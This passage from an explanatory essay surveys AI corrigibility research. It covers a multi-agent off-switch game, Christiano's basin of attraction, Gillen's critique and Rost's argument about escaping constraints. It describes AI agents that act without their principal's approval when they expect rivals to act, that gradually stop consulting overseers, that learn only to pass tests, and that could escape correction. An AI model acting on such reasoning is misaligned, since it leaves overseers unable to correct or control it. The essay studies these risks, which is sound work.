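So an overseer who can recognise danger can be useful even if she doesn't know what the agent should do instead. However, the designer has to specify in advance which moves are unsafe, and a much weaker principal may not know. In a second test, language models with 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate their oversight, but it doesn't show how people would behave in the human's place.

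### Several agents at once

An agent that would defer if it were alone may stop deferring when it expects another agent to act first. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with two countries whose AI systems have both detected a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second shuts down |
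|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First shuts down | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system shuts down, the first does best to wait for its government's approval. The two systems also do best if both wait, which gives each of them 6. But if either expects the other to act, it does better to act too, and then each gets 3. With these payoffs, a system should stop waiting once it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

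This can happen even when everyone has the same goal. For a noisily rational principal and a normally distributed belief with mean m and standard deviation s, Agrawal and colleagues show that a single agent gains by deferring, or at least doesn't lose, exactly when

|m| ≤ s² / 2β.

With s = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that values its act at 0.4 will defer. If a second agent is going to act, and the two acts together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the first agent's act adds 0.55. That exceeds the limit, so the first agent goes ahead without asking.

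If the value of the two acts together is the sum of their separate values, agents that each defer alone will also defer as a group. Agrawal and colleagues show that even a small departure from that sum can stop the group from deferring. Better-informed agents exceed the limit more easily, because halving s cuts the limit to a quarter.

The agents in this model defer because they are uncertain. An agent with Nayebi's weights would wait whatever the others did. But in the two-country example, it would get a payoff of 2 while its rival got 4, so its government might be tempted to lower the weight on deference.

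### Would a roughly corrigible agent improve itself?

None of these designs is likely to work perfectly at first, so it matters whether a slightly flawed version would help people fix it. Paul Christiano thinks it would. Even an agent that only roughly knows what its overseer wants can tell that she would like it to understand her better. It should therefore help correct its own errors and build successors closer to what she wants. Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, because an agent with small errors moves back towards what its overseer wants.

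*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) is based on a similar hope. It proposes an AI whose one overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. This goes further than indifference, because people can't guide an agent very well if they don't know what it is doing. An AI with this objective would have a reason to keep its off switch working and to tell its principal about its own flaws.

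Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that developers can repair the faults they see, but expects them to run out of visible faults long before they have fixed the important ones. Someone who could test a cargo ship only on a lake could fix every leak found there and still know little about how the ship would survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust. Shipbuilders address this by calculating the stresses in advance. Gillen argues that nobody can yet do the same for an AI that has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives.

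In one of Gillen's examples, which is especially relevant to a growing capability gap, training produces an agent that consults an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. The agent looks thoroughly corrigible in early tests, but as it learns, it consults the overseer less and less, and eventually stops. This can happen without anyone making a new mistake, and even the agent may not foresee it. If developers notice a warning sign and train it away, they may only be teaching the agent to pass the test.

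A reader of Gillen's post asks why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the agent notices that something is going wrong and still wants to report it. Gillen agrees that this is possible but thinks many such changes happen too quickly, because people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it all at once. The reader replies that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with plenty of doubts along the way. Gillen accepts the comparison, in which the developers are like a pastor trying to notice the doubts in time, and concedes that pastors sometimes succeed.

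Another reader returns to the dispute over fully updated deference, arguing that an agent that reasons well about what people want can eventually stop relying on their corrections safely. Gillen answers that the agent has to remain corrigible even if its designers gave it the wrong goal.

Gillen seems right that an agent's willingness to help can't fix a fault that neither it nor its developers can detect, but it doesn't follow that such faults are almost certain to remain. Gillen bases this estimate on imagining ways an AI could pass every test and still go wrong, and admits that this method could exaggerate the risk by rewarding people for thinking up far-fetched faults. There is little evidence to settle the question. When Max Harms spoke to Wiblin in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the single-objective proposal by training a model on it or building a benchmark.

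Harms has also doubted whether the proposal would work for a superintelligent agent, comparing its principal to a preschooler who can't really check an adult's plans, even if the adult wants the child to be able to correct mistakes. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026) replies that the AI would understand its principal better as it grew more capable, until it approximately shared her values. If so, it would need her corrections less as she became less able to give them. But this requires the AI to learn her values while she can still notice errors in what it has learned.

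### Values, architecture or limited ability

Rost argues that a far superior agent that accepts correction is accepting constraints it could overcome, which seems to require one of three things: the agent values accepting them, its architecture makes escape impossible, or it lacks the ability to escape. Getting the agent to value accepting the constraints requires developers to give it the right values, which is the problem they hoped to avoid. Nobody has demonstrated an architecture that makes escape impossible for an agent this capable. An agent that lacks the ability to escape contradicts the assumption that it is far superior.

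Utility indifference, incomplete preferences and Nayebi's five scores all depend on the agent's values, but these values are much simpler than everything people care about. This is an advantage because "wait for approval" is far easier to specify than a good life. Golden Handcuffs combines values with architecture, because a fixed rule transfers control when the agent's own forecast turns bad. The design also limits what the agent can achieve. Rost's third option may be more useful than it sounds, because an agent can be far better than its principal at medicine and still be unable to disable a switch if its designers never give it the means. Such a limit is harder to maintain when the agent's skills are broad.

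Rost's example of a powerful agent that accepted limits is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he was only human, and other Romans could see what he was doing and punish him for overstaying. Later emergency powers have tended to expand when such checks weakened, and a radically superior agent would weaken all of them at once.

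Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that a capable agent might choose to remain correctable because it is more effective when people trust it. This would need no special design, but the agent would remain correctable only as long as it gained more from people's trust than from the freedom to ignore them.
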